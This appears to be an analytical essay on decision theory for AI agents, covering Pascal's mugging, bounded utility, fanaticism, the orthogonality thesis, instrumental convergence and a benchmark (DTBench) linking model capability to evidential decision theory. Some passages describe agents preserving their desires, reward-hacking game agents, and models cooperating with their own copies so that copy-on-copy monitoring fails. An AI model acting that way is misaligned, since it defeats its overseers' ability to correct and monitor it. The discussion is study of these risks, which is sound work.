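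In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). He values happy days without limit and has no aversion to risk, so he calculates an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one and hands over the wallet. Every value in the story is finite, so Pascal can't escape the conclusion by rejecting infinite values, as critics of his original wager do.

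Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty, because a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ is reasonable for such a promise. A prize of 10¹⁰⁰ lives might also be manageable, since a full description of the mugger's powers could easily take more than 332 bits, which brings the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The difficulty arises with numbers like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which are short to describe but far too large for a penalty on description length to offset.

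The story also works without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals only to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

### Caps and thresholds

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ units. The expected value of the prize is 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ units, so an agent that maximises expected units accepts the gamble. An agent would refuse if its utility had an upper limit of 10¹², or if it ignored probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵.

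| Agent | Value it gives the prize | Probability it uses | Expected gain before the fee | Pays 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or threshold | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Yes |
| Utility capped at 10¹² | 10¹² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | No |
| Utility capped at 10²² | 10²² | 10⁻²⁰ | 100 | Yes |
| Ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵ | 10³⁰ | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ignores probabilities below 10⁻²⁵ | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Yes |

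All five agents agree about the facts. Evidence could change the figure of 10⁻²⁰, which also depends on the agent's prior, but an agent couldn't learn from any observation whether to cap its utility at 10¹² or at 10²². The cap is part of what the agent values, and the threshold is part of how it decides. Ordinary capability tests wouldn't reveal either number, because the five agents act alike whenever payoffs are below 10¹² and probabilities are above 10⁻¹⁵.

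A cap also has odd effects. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, describes an immortal pleasure-seeker that reaches its limit after a million years and then starves, because nothing it could do has any more value to it. A cap that seems generous when designers choose it may turn out too low if the agent's task grows, as it would for an agent trying to reduce the suffering of an expanding population. An upper limit also doesn't protect an agent from Yudkowsky's original mugger, who threatens to kill people. To refuse him, the agent also needs a lower limit, beyond which further deaths hardly count.

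### Expected utilities that don't exist

If an agent's utility is unbounded, its expected utilities may not exist, which may be a worse problem than Pascal's mugging. Expected utility is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by its utility and adding up the results. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every term is 1 and the sum is infinite. If every second utility is negative, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

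De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that agents with something like a universal prior can't avoid this if their utility is computable and unbounded. In the proof, an agent faces a black box that takes in a number and returns another. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one, k. It gives positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen, and some positive computable function is a lower bound on these probabilities.

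List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n returns for input k. No computable function F can stay above B. If one did, a program could look up its own position p in the list and return F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), a contradiction. With a little more work, one can show that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often.

For each of these record-setting programs, there is another that fits all the agent's data and then returns a result whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record. The utilities therefore grow as fast as B, while the probabilities can shrink no faster than their computable lower bound. Infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge. If the utility function is bounded, the sum is always finite.

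More evidence doesn't help, because the proof applies after any finite number of observations. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If such an agent's utility has no computable upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

This version assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc admits is philosophically questionable. An agent could also avoid the result by excluding some computable environments, or by having a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. The theorem is therefore a reason for an ideal agent with a universal prior to have some bound, but bounds of 10¹² and 10²² both satisfy it.

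### The devil at the deathbed

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why every rule that refuses the mugger without relying on something as arbitrary as a cap has a drawback. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues in this way, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. But after 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

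Any way of ranking such tickets must have at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is large enough that the gamble is better.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

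An agent that isn't timid will accept some version of every trade. If its preferences are also transitive, it must prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes it reckless.

The agents in the table respond differently to the devil. If each year is worth one unit, an agent with a cap of 10¹² stops after 12 trades, with a 98.8% chance of living 10¹² years. An agent that ignores probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵ makes about 34,500 trades before it refuses, and by then it is almost certain to die. A threshold low enough to seem harmless can therefore protect an agent from the mugger without protecting it from the devil. An intransitive agent might prefer each ticket to the one before but prefer the first to the last. It would then pay a small fee to get its first ticket back, and the devil could repeat the trades.

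Ordinary risk aversion doesn't solve the problem. An agent whose utility is the square root of its units values the prize of 10³⁰ at 10¹⁵ and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of it at 10⁻⁵, so it refuses. But if the mugger raises the offer to 10⁶⁰ units, the expected utility becomes 10¹⁰ and the agent pays. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a popular theory in which agents give less weight to the probability of good outcomes has the same problem. An agent that squares the probability, for example, refuses 10³⁰ units but accepts 10⁵⁰. Either kind of agent is timid only if its utility function has an upper limit.

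Timidity makes an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose an agent values the total number of good lives that ever exist, up to a limit of 10¹². If it learns that distant galaxies once contained more than 10¹² good lives, it stops caring whether it saves a million people here. The agent could instead cap only the value of the difference it makes, but then it would be judging the world by its own contribution, which seems out of place in an agent trying to do good impartially.

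### The defence of fanaticism

Philosophers often call recklessness fanaticism, and few have defended it, but Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) does. Its main example is a choice between donating $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and donating it to research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson argues that donating to the research can be better even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

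Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust some intuitions, but it doesn't show that refusing a mugger is the same kind of mistake.

Wilkinson also gives a version of the devil's trades, and concedes that an opponent may find rejecting one of the trades more acceptable than fanaticism. A stronger argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The capped agent violates this principle. It prefers a 90% chance of 2 units to 1 unit for certain, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.8. If we multiply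 both payoffs by 10¹², it prefers the sure thing, because its utility for both prizes is 10¹² and it has only a 90% chance of winning the gamble.

An agent that ignores small probabilities can satisfy Scale Independence, but it is extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, it will sacrifice almost anything for a large enough prize if the probability is just above the threshold, and nothing if it is just below. Wilkinson considers fanaticism more plausible than either alternative, at least for moral choices. People deciding about their own lives have more reason to care about the likely outcome, since they won't live long enough for low-probability gambles to average out.

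Fanaticism also has a serious drawback. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2ⁿ units if the first tails comes on toss n. The expected value is infinite, so an agent whose utility is linear and unbounded prefers the game to any amount it could actually win. Suppose this agent must choose between two contracts based on the same series of tosses. Contract A pays 2ⁿ + 1. Contract B pays 2ⁿ + 2, but lets the agent exchange its winnings for a new St Petersburg game after seeing them.

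Whatever contract B pays, the agent will want to exchange the winnings for a fresh game. The agent foresees this and regards B as a slow way of getting that game. This is worse than A, so it chooses A. It is then certain to be one unit poorer than if it had chosen B and kept the winnings. An agent would avoid this loss if it could bind itself not to exchange, or if it considered games with infinitely many possible prizes impossible.

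Because both sides face strong objections, one intermediate position is that rationality permits a range of attitudes, some quite fanatical and others not. If so, an agent could become more rational without becoming more or less willing to pay the mugger.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The proposal to ignore very unlikely outcomes goes back at least to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Two modern arguments support it. One is that agents with limited time and memory can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any usable rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. The other, from Bradley Monton, is that people live only once, and someone who spends their life pursuing very unlikely payoffs will almost certainly get none of them.

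Wilkinson answers that if a rule must tolerate small errors, so must the rule about which probabilities to ignore. Someone who may ignore probabilities below some small number may also ignore those below twice that number, then three times, and eventually every probability. Defenders of ignoring small probabilities could avoid this by setting an exact threshold, but they would need a reason for choosing it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive a threshold from an assumption behind expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains.

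The simple version of the rule also depends on how finely the agent divides up the outcomes. In 60 coin tosses, each exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, so an agent that ignored every outcome with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ would have nothing left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem, called tail discounting. The agent sorts the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties.

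Opponents can exploit agents that ignore small risks. In an example from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a man ignores all probabilities of 1 in 20 or less. A friend offers to roll a 20-sided die repeatedly, paying him a penny for any number except 20 and taking everything he owns on a 20. The man sees no way to lose, but he has about a 64% chance of ruin within 20 rolls. A lower threshold gives much better protection. An agent that uses tail discounting with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ would have to play about 10¹⁵ rounds before ruin became likely.

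### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the agent's prior, whereas the remedies so far change what the agent values or how it decides. If a mugger controls the fate of X people, very few of them can be in a position like the agent's, where one decision settles what happens to everyone else. The agent's prior probability of being in such a position should therefore be roughly 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Raising the stakes then doesn't help the mugger, because the probability falls as fast as the payoff rises.

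The penalty still allows people to believe that they can influence the future of the galaxies. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, the universe within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and the prior probability of being one of the few early humans whose actions affect all of it is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more.

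Much larger numbers lead to strange conclusions. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. You refuse, and he tears open the sky to prove his powers. Nobody could take in enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, so you must remain certain that he won't save them. You would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, because you could then affect them all.

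An agent could perhaps behave sensibly despite these beliefs. If the sky is a billion times more likely to tear open when the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/X to 10⁹/X. With X lives at stake, the agent expects to save a billion lives, so it pays. Its response depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger chose. But Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that hands over five dollars while almost certain that doing so achieves nothing. He thought a sensible person who saw the sky open would decide the original probability was a mistake and replace it with a better one. An ideal Bayesian never revises its prior this way, but reasoners with limited computing power may have to.

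The leverage penalty isn't enough on its own either. If the chance of saving X lives is exactly 1/X for every X, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is again infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, and he knew of no better candidate. As far as he could tell, the combination would be correct in a multiverse containing every mathematically possible universe, where universes with longer programs have smaller shares of reality and each universe's share is split among its parts. He admitted that he found the idea of such shares confusing.

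### Whether exploitation forces agents to maximise expected utility

A well-known argument holds that sufficiently capable agents will all maximise expected utility, because others could exploit them if they didn't. It relies on a theorem about four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
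- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both are mixed in the same way with a chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and keep B when that chance is large enough.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. According to the argument, a series of trades can lead an agent that violates any of the conditions to a guaranteed loss, and capable agents will avoid such losses.

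Continuity is the condition that matters most for tiny probabilities, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome, whether the risk were 10%, 0.1% or 10⁻²⁰. It may be paying far too much, but each payment reduces its risk, so it never suffers a certain loss.

The threat of exploitation also gives agents less reason to satisfy the other three conditions than the argument requires. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle in which the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet boards survive in competitive markets. A rival can exploit such a cycle only if it knows about the cycle and controls the right goods. A rival with those advantages may find it easier to lie or use force, neither of which requires the victim to have inconsistent preferences. Consistency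 can also be impractical, because calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world can be intractable.

An agent may even have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor would have to give up at least one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would regard as paying to be worse off. The risk of exploitation probably pushes agents towards consistency in situations they meet often, especially when rivals might profit from their mistakes. This pressure is much weaker for offers that an agent may never receive.

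Even if every capable agent did end up maximising expected utility, we could not predict how it would answer the mugger, because the theorem shows only that some utility function fits the agent's choices. If anything can count as an outcome, some utility function fits any behaviour. For example, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for the apple may value different foods at different times.

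Even if utility must increase with the number of units, the agents capped at 10¹² and 10²² both maximise expected utility, and no series of trades would leave either worse off for differing from the other. The uncapped agent also meets all four conditions, as long as its gambles have finitely many outcomes. It might still refuse the mugger, but only if it knew of a better long shot to spend its money on.

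In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the ideal agent AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. They find that fixing its prior also leaves open how to calculate expected utility. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of its history and then stop. One can read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as complete ignorance about what comes next, and the two readings lead to different calculations.

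Reflection wouldn't necessarily lead these agents to agree. The agent capped at 10¹² would decline to raise its cap to 10²², because it would then give up 1 unit for gambles it now values at 10⁻⁸ units. The uncapped agent would decline to adopt a cap because, by its own calculation, it would lose 10¹⁰ units each time a mugger made the offer.

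## Philosophical arguments: final goals and the weights between them

The agents that declined to change their caps judged the change by the values they already had. If every agent has to judge changes this way, becoming smarter will rarely give it a reason to adopt new final goals, and agents that start with different goals will usually keep them. Much of the philosophical dispute over orthogonality is about whether agents could judge changes by any other standard.

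### Hume's argument

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because acting also takes a desire. Suppose two people both know that a bridge is about to collapse. One runs to stop the traffic, and the other, who wants dramatic footage, takes out a camera. More information about the bridge would only help each of them do what they already want. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact, including any facts about morality, and still care only about paperclips.

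Bostrom draws support from Hume's theory but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might even work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire. Any of these would make it possible for a highly capable agent to have a pointless goal, but we can't infer from them how often training would produce such an agent.

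### Moral truths that motivate

In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a machine better than people at every kind of reasoning would also be better at ethics, and would therefore work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the machine would act on this conclusion only if three disputed claims were all true. The claims are that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (which he calls a kind of cognitivism), and that any such agent that knows them must act on them (a strong form of internalism). He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

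If the claim about motivation is false, a machine built to win at Go could work out that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and carry on, because it cares only about Go. If there are no objective moral truths, greater intelligence might even lead it away from moral conclusions, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. A smarter agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Likewise, if "bad" means only "bad for winning at Go", the machine will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad in itself. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but admits that most of his case for stable goals fails if it is true.

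Each claim is fairly popular on its own. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that 65% of metaethics specialists in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less drawn to internalism than other philosophers are, so the true figure is probably lower.

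Dung argues that even realism and internalism together wouldn't guarantee a moral machine. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. Strict internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say that the professor only uses moral words and doesn't make genuine moral judgements. A machine could likewise write brilliant ethics papers and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalists would say the same about it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include caring about morality, so an opponent who insisted that a machine without genuine moral judgements isn't fully intelligent would be using a different definition.

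Moral realism may still make agreement more likely. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is a decent chance that people and AI systems would come to share moral values if moral truths were as real as mathematical ones. But it acknowledges that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones.

If moral knowledge does motivate agents, some may have a reason to avoid it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, suggests that people might prefer not to learn moral facts that would make them act against their own interests. A paperclip-maker that foresaw that studying ethics would change its goal would have the same motive to stay ignorant, so its goal could remain stable.

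### Whether a smarter agent would see that some goals are pointless

A more direct objection is based on how much smarter than humans an agent could be. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who complains that people who accept the practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. On this view, an agent millions of times smarter than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing, that paperclips are not, and that Parfit's man is wrong to ignore pain on future Tuesdays. Neither mathematical nor moral truths can be observed, and since such an agent would have to discover the mathematical ones, it should be able to discover the moral ones too. We can imagine a brilliant machine that misses these moral truths, just as we can imagine one that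 rejects the theory of evolution, but we don't expect anyone to build either.

The last point is a good one, because being able to imagine an agent doesn't show that training will produce it. The comparison with mathematics is weaker, because false mathematical claims often lead to contradictions and wanting only paperclips does not. One reply is that the possible outlooks are like a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a coherent set of beliefs and values. Reasoning moves an agent along a strand towards greater coherence, but nothing visible distinguishes the cluster that contains the truth. Supporters of the objection answer that reasoning also gives people new insights, which can change which cluster they reach.

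*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the usual argument for stable goals, in which an agent judges any new goal by its current one. In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. On this argument, she never failed to pursue a goal she had, because she was painting on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second. The argument has some support in the theory of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes one interpretation on which an agent who intends an end but not the necessary means can become coherent by dropping the end.

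A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her decision will prevent it. This reply is convincing if she cares today about how the wall will look tomorrow. But an agent might instead want to satisfy whatever goal it has at each moment, and it would then swap its present goal for a very easy one. Both kinds of agent could be excellent planners, so whether a goal is stable depends partly on what kind of goal it is.

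People change their goals after thinking about them, which may seem to count against goal stability. Häggström's explanation is that people don't clearly know what their final goals are, so they try out different ones. Dung suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, which nobody gives up after reflection. But if an agent's goals are unclear, it can't simply choose what serves them best, and its way of reasoning may help determine what it ends up valuing. Systems trained on human writing might be in this position.

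### Evolved intelligence and human values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also challenges the separation of intelligence and values, arguing that natural selection shaped both together. For example, a bitter taste is unpleasant and also predicts poison. Values direct an animal's attention to the few facts that matter to it. An agent without them would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Working out which possibilities are relevant is a version of the frame problem in AI.

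This is a good argument that a capable agent needs some values, but it doesn't establish which ones. Chess programs cope with the huge number of sequences of moves by scoring positions and ignoring most of the bad ones, and the program with the flipped sign used the same method to lose.

The argument is stronger as an account of what training produces. Language models learn from text written by people who mostly followed ordinary moral norms, so a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". Its developers wanted a good predictor of text, and they got many human moral judgements with it. Thorstad similarly notes that language models' understanding of morality makes them less likely to exploit badly worded instructions.

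However, being able to predict a moral judgement is different from caring about it. Dung also points out that developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for certain results, to train systems towards almost any measurable target. Some game-playing programs have learned to go around in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with such varied rewards. If they couldn't, becoming very capable would narrow the range of goals that training could produce, even if other goals remained possible.

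### Goals as a path

Häggström imagines an agent's final goal moving along a path through the space of all possible goals as the agent revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, such a path could end at almost any goal, and most agents stay close to where they began. If the Tall Order is true, it can end only at the goal that objective morality prescribes, or at one of a few goals if morality sometimes permits more than one choice. The path might also never settle.

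Reflection could also lead agents to a moderate number of end points, depending on the goals they start with. Two agents with slightly different starting goals might reach the same final goals, while a third might reach very different ones. Designers could not choose any final goal they liked, but they could try to give a system starting goals that lead to the right end point. Agents may also change their goals for reasons other than reflection. For example, an agent facing blackmail may change its goals to protect what it currently values.

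This picture allows partial convergence, a possibility between "all goals are equally stable" and "everyone discovers morality". Nobody has shown how many end points there are. The spider's web suggests several, and the paperclip argument suggests very many. Even a single valley could have a wide, flat floor. Agents might all come to value happiness, knowledge and beauty but stop at different points because they disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for another.

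### Weights that reflection may leave open

Suppose two agents agree that happiness is good and suffering is bad, but the first thinks one day of happiness makes up for one day of agony, and the second thinks it takes 100. Now consider a life with ten happy days for every day of agony, and suppose the agents agree about everything that happens in it. The first agent values every eleven days at 10 − 1 = 9, so it considers the life well worth living. The second values them at 10 − 100 = −90, so it thinks it would be better if the life had never begun.

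Small differences in how agents weigh the present against the future can matter even more. An agent that discounts future lives by 2% a year, simply because they are in the future, would save one person today rather than 390 million people 1,000 years from now. An agent that doesn't discount would save the 390 million.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 explains why consistency doesn't settle such weights. Harsanyi asked how a society should combine its members' interests. Suppose that each member, and society as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then society's utility must have the form

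W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + a constant,

where each U is one member's utility and each w is a fixed weight. The condition about indifference means that society's ranking can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Expected utility also makes an even mixture of two gambles worth the average of the two, for every member and for society. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has both features. A stronger condition, that society prefers one gamble to another if some members do and nobody objects, allows all the weights to be positive.

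The same mathematics applies if the Us are one agent's final goals instead of different people's utilities. The theorem then gives a reason to add up the goals with fixed weights, but weights of 1:1 and 1:100 both satisfy all its conditions. Even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until somebody decides how the goals' scales compare, because multiplying U₁ by ten and dividing w₁ by ten changes none of the agent's choices. Harsanyi favoured giving everyone equal weight, but this required a separate judgement about how one person's gains compare with another's.

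Forethought calls such choices "free parameters" in ethics and doubts that people would all settle them the same way. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. People also differ in how they reflect, for example in how much they trust their first intuitions compared with a simple theory. If there is an objectively correct exchange rate, agents might find it by reasoning better, but they would still have to care about it. If there isn't, an agent can become perfectly consistent without its weights moving any closer to another agent's.

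### How much a difference in weights costs

Two agents each have K units of money to spend on two goods, X and Y, which cost one unit each. The first agent values a unit of X at 10 and a unit of Y at 1, and the second values them the other way around. The first therefore spends everything on X, which is worth 10K to it but only K to the second. The second would have spent the money on Y and gained 10K, so by its standards the first agent's choice loses 90% of the attainable value. The same is true with the agents reversed, and the loss is 90% however large K is.

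The loss can be smaller if each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The comparison below keeps the 10:1 weights but varies how value grows with the quantity of each good. Each agent divides its budget in the way it values most, and the percentages show how much of the attainable value that division loses by the other agent's standards.

| Value of a quantity n of either good, before weighting | K = 10 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
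|---|---|---|---|
| n | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Square root of n | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Natural logarithm of 1 + n | 86% | 29% | 14% |
| n up to 100 units, then no further gain | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that wealth will remove the disagreement. If value grows with the square root of the amount of each good, the first agent spends about 1% of any budget on Y, so the loss stays at 80%. If value grows logarithmically, the agent spends close to a tenth of a large budget on Y. The loss then stays constant in absolute terms but shrinks as a share of the attainable value, which keeps growing. If there is a limit to how much of each good anyone could want, a rich enough agent buys that much of both.

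Forethought gives a reason to expect less harmony than the lower rows suggest. As agents get richer, they will tend to spend a larger share of their money on whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns. Suppose an agent values n units of comfort at the natural logarithm of 1 + n, and each shrine to itself at a constant 0.001. If a unit of comfort and a shrine each cost 1, the agent buys 999 units of comfort and then only shrines. With a budget of a million, it spends 99.9% of its money on shrines. Two agents that seemed to want the same things when they were poor could therefore want very different things once they are rich.

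Trade may prevent some of the loss. If one unit of money could buy something that counted as 0.9 units of X and 0.9 units of Y, each agent would value it at 9.9, which is 99% of the best it could do alone. Forethought's example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. Such combinations don't always exist. Two people who want to devote everything to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also changes what agents do without making their values more similar.

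### What agents with random desires have in common

Agents with different goals and weights may still act alike, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines how far this holds by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. Each possible outcome gets its own random value, with none favoured in advance. If the agent has just two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, however the choice is set up. Knowing that it is intelligent doesn't tell us whether it will choose to gather resources.

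When there are more options or further choices to come, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average of several random values, so the act is seldom the best or worst option. In one example with three acts, the most predictable had a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable had 29%.

The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. It may care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes: a with its desires kept, b with its desires kept, and a with its desires changed. If the values of these outcomes come independently from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and two of the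 three involve keeping them.

Finally, the agent favours acts that lead to more choices later. If it sees a list of ten prizes, one for each of the next ten days, and may take only one, the first is its favourite 10% of the time, so it waits the other 90% of the time.

This last tendency is different from a drive to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. The results also don't support a general drive for self-improvement. An agent usually can't predict what a smarter version of itself will do, so improving itself may leave more to chance.

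Tarsney thinks default tendencies of this kind should at least stop developers from being extremely confident that their own system lacks them. But Gallow's percentages depend on how the desires are selected, and training doesn't select them at random. Gallow accepts the assumption of random selection only to test Bostrom's argument, and calls for empirical work on which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

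## Comparisons across models: attitudes in decision theory

Gallow's call for evidence about what AI systems are likely to want also applies to how they decide. The formal arguments allow a very capable agent to follow any of several decision theories, but the training that makes systems capable may still tend to produce agents that follow one in particular. Researchers can look for such a tendency by giving weak and strong language models the same problems and comparing their answers.

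Developers have a practical reason to study models' attitudes to decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same language model, notes that a model inclined towards evidential decision theory (EDT) might cooperate with copies of itself without communicating. That would make using one copy to monitor another riskier, though other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with such a model.

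### Questions with and without correct answers

Most of the evidence comes from the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), created by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents do. Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the paper on extracting money from causal decision theorists, wrote the vast majority of the questions.

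Of these questions, 407 measure capability and have objectively correct answers. They ask, for example, what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend in a given scenario. Someone who thinks CDT is mistaken should still answer that it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, random guessing would score 40%. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's makers believe a perfect reasoner would score 100% or very close to it.

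The other 130 questions measure attitudes and have no correct answers. They ask what the model itself would recommend, mostly in cases where EDT and CDT disagree. For example, one describes XOR blackmail, where EDT recommends paying and CDT doesn't, and asks whether the agent should pay. A model's attitude score is the share of its answers that match EDT's recommendation.

Some attitude questions measure more than a model's attitude toward decision theory. In one, Alice is programming an AI agent with an AI assistant's help. The assistant notices that her program will make the agent behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one, and the question is whether it must warn her. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but a convinced evidential decision theorist might also say no, for instance because they don't think an assistant has to raise every such point. One of the benchmark's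 makers, commenting under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card for an earlier Claude model, counted 16 responses to such questions that had probably lowered that model's score.

### The correlation between capability and attitude

Models that do better on the capability questions also agree more often with EDT on the attitude questions, with a correlation of 0.8 across all the models tested. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowers the correlation only to 0.78. The results differ a great deal within single companies.

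| Correlation of agreement with EDT with… | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score, a more general measure of ability | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date (for Anthropic, flagship models only) | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Capability on DTBench therefore accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models, 64% across all models, and 30% among OpenAI's.

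These figures cannot establish that greater capability changes a model's attitude. Anthropic's newer models are also its more capable ones, and release date predicts their attitudes as well as capability does. Anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next, such as the training text or the methods for shaping a model's character, would produce the same correlation. A company's models also share much of their training, so they are not independent tests. The gap between 0.97 and 0.55 suggests that something specific to each developer matters, although correlations also tend to be lower when the sampled models differ less from one another.

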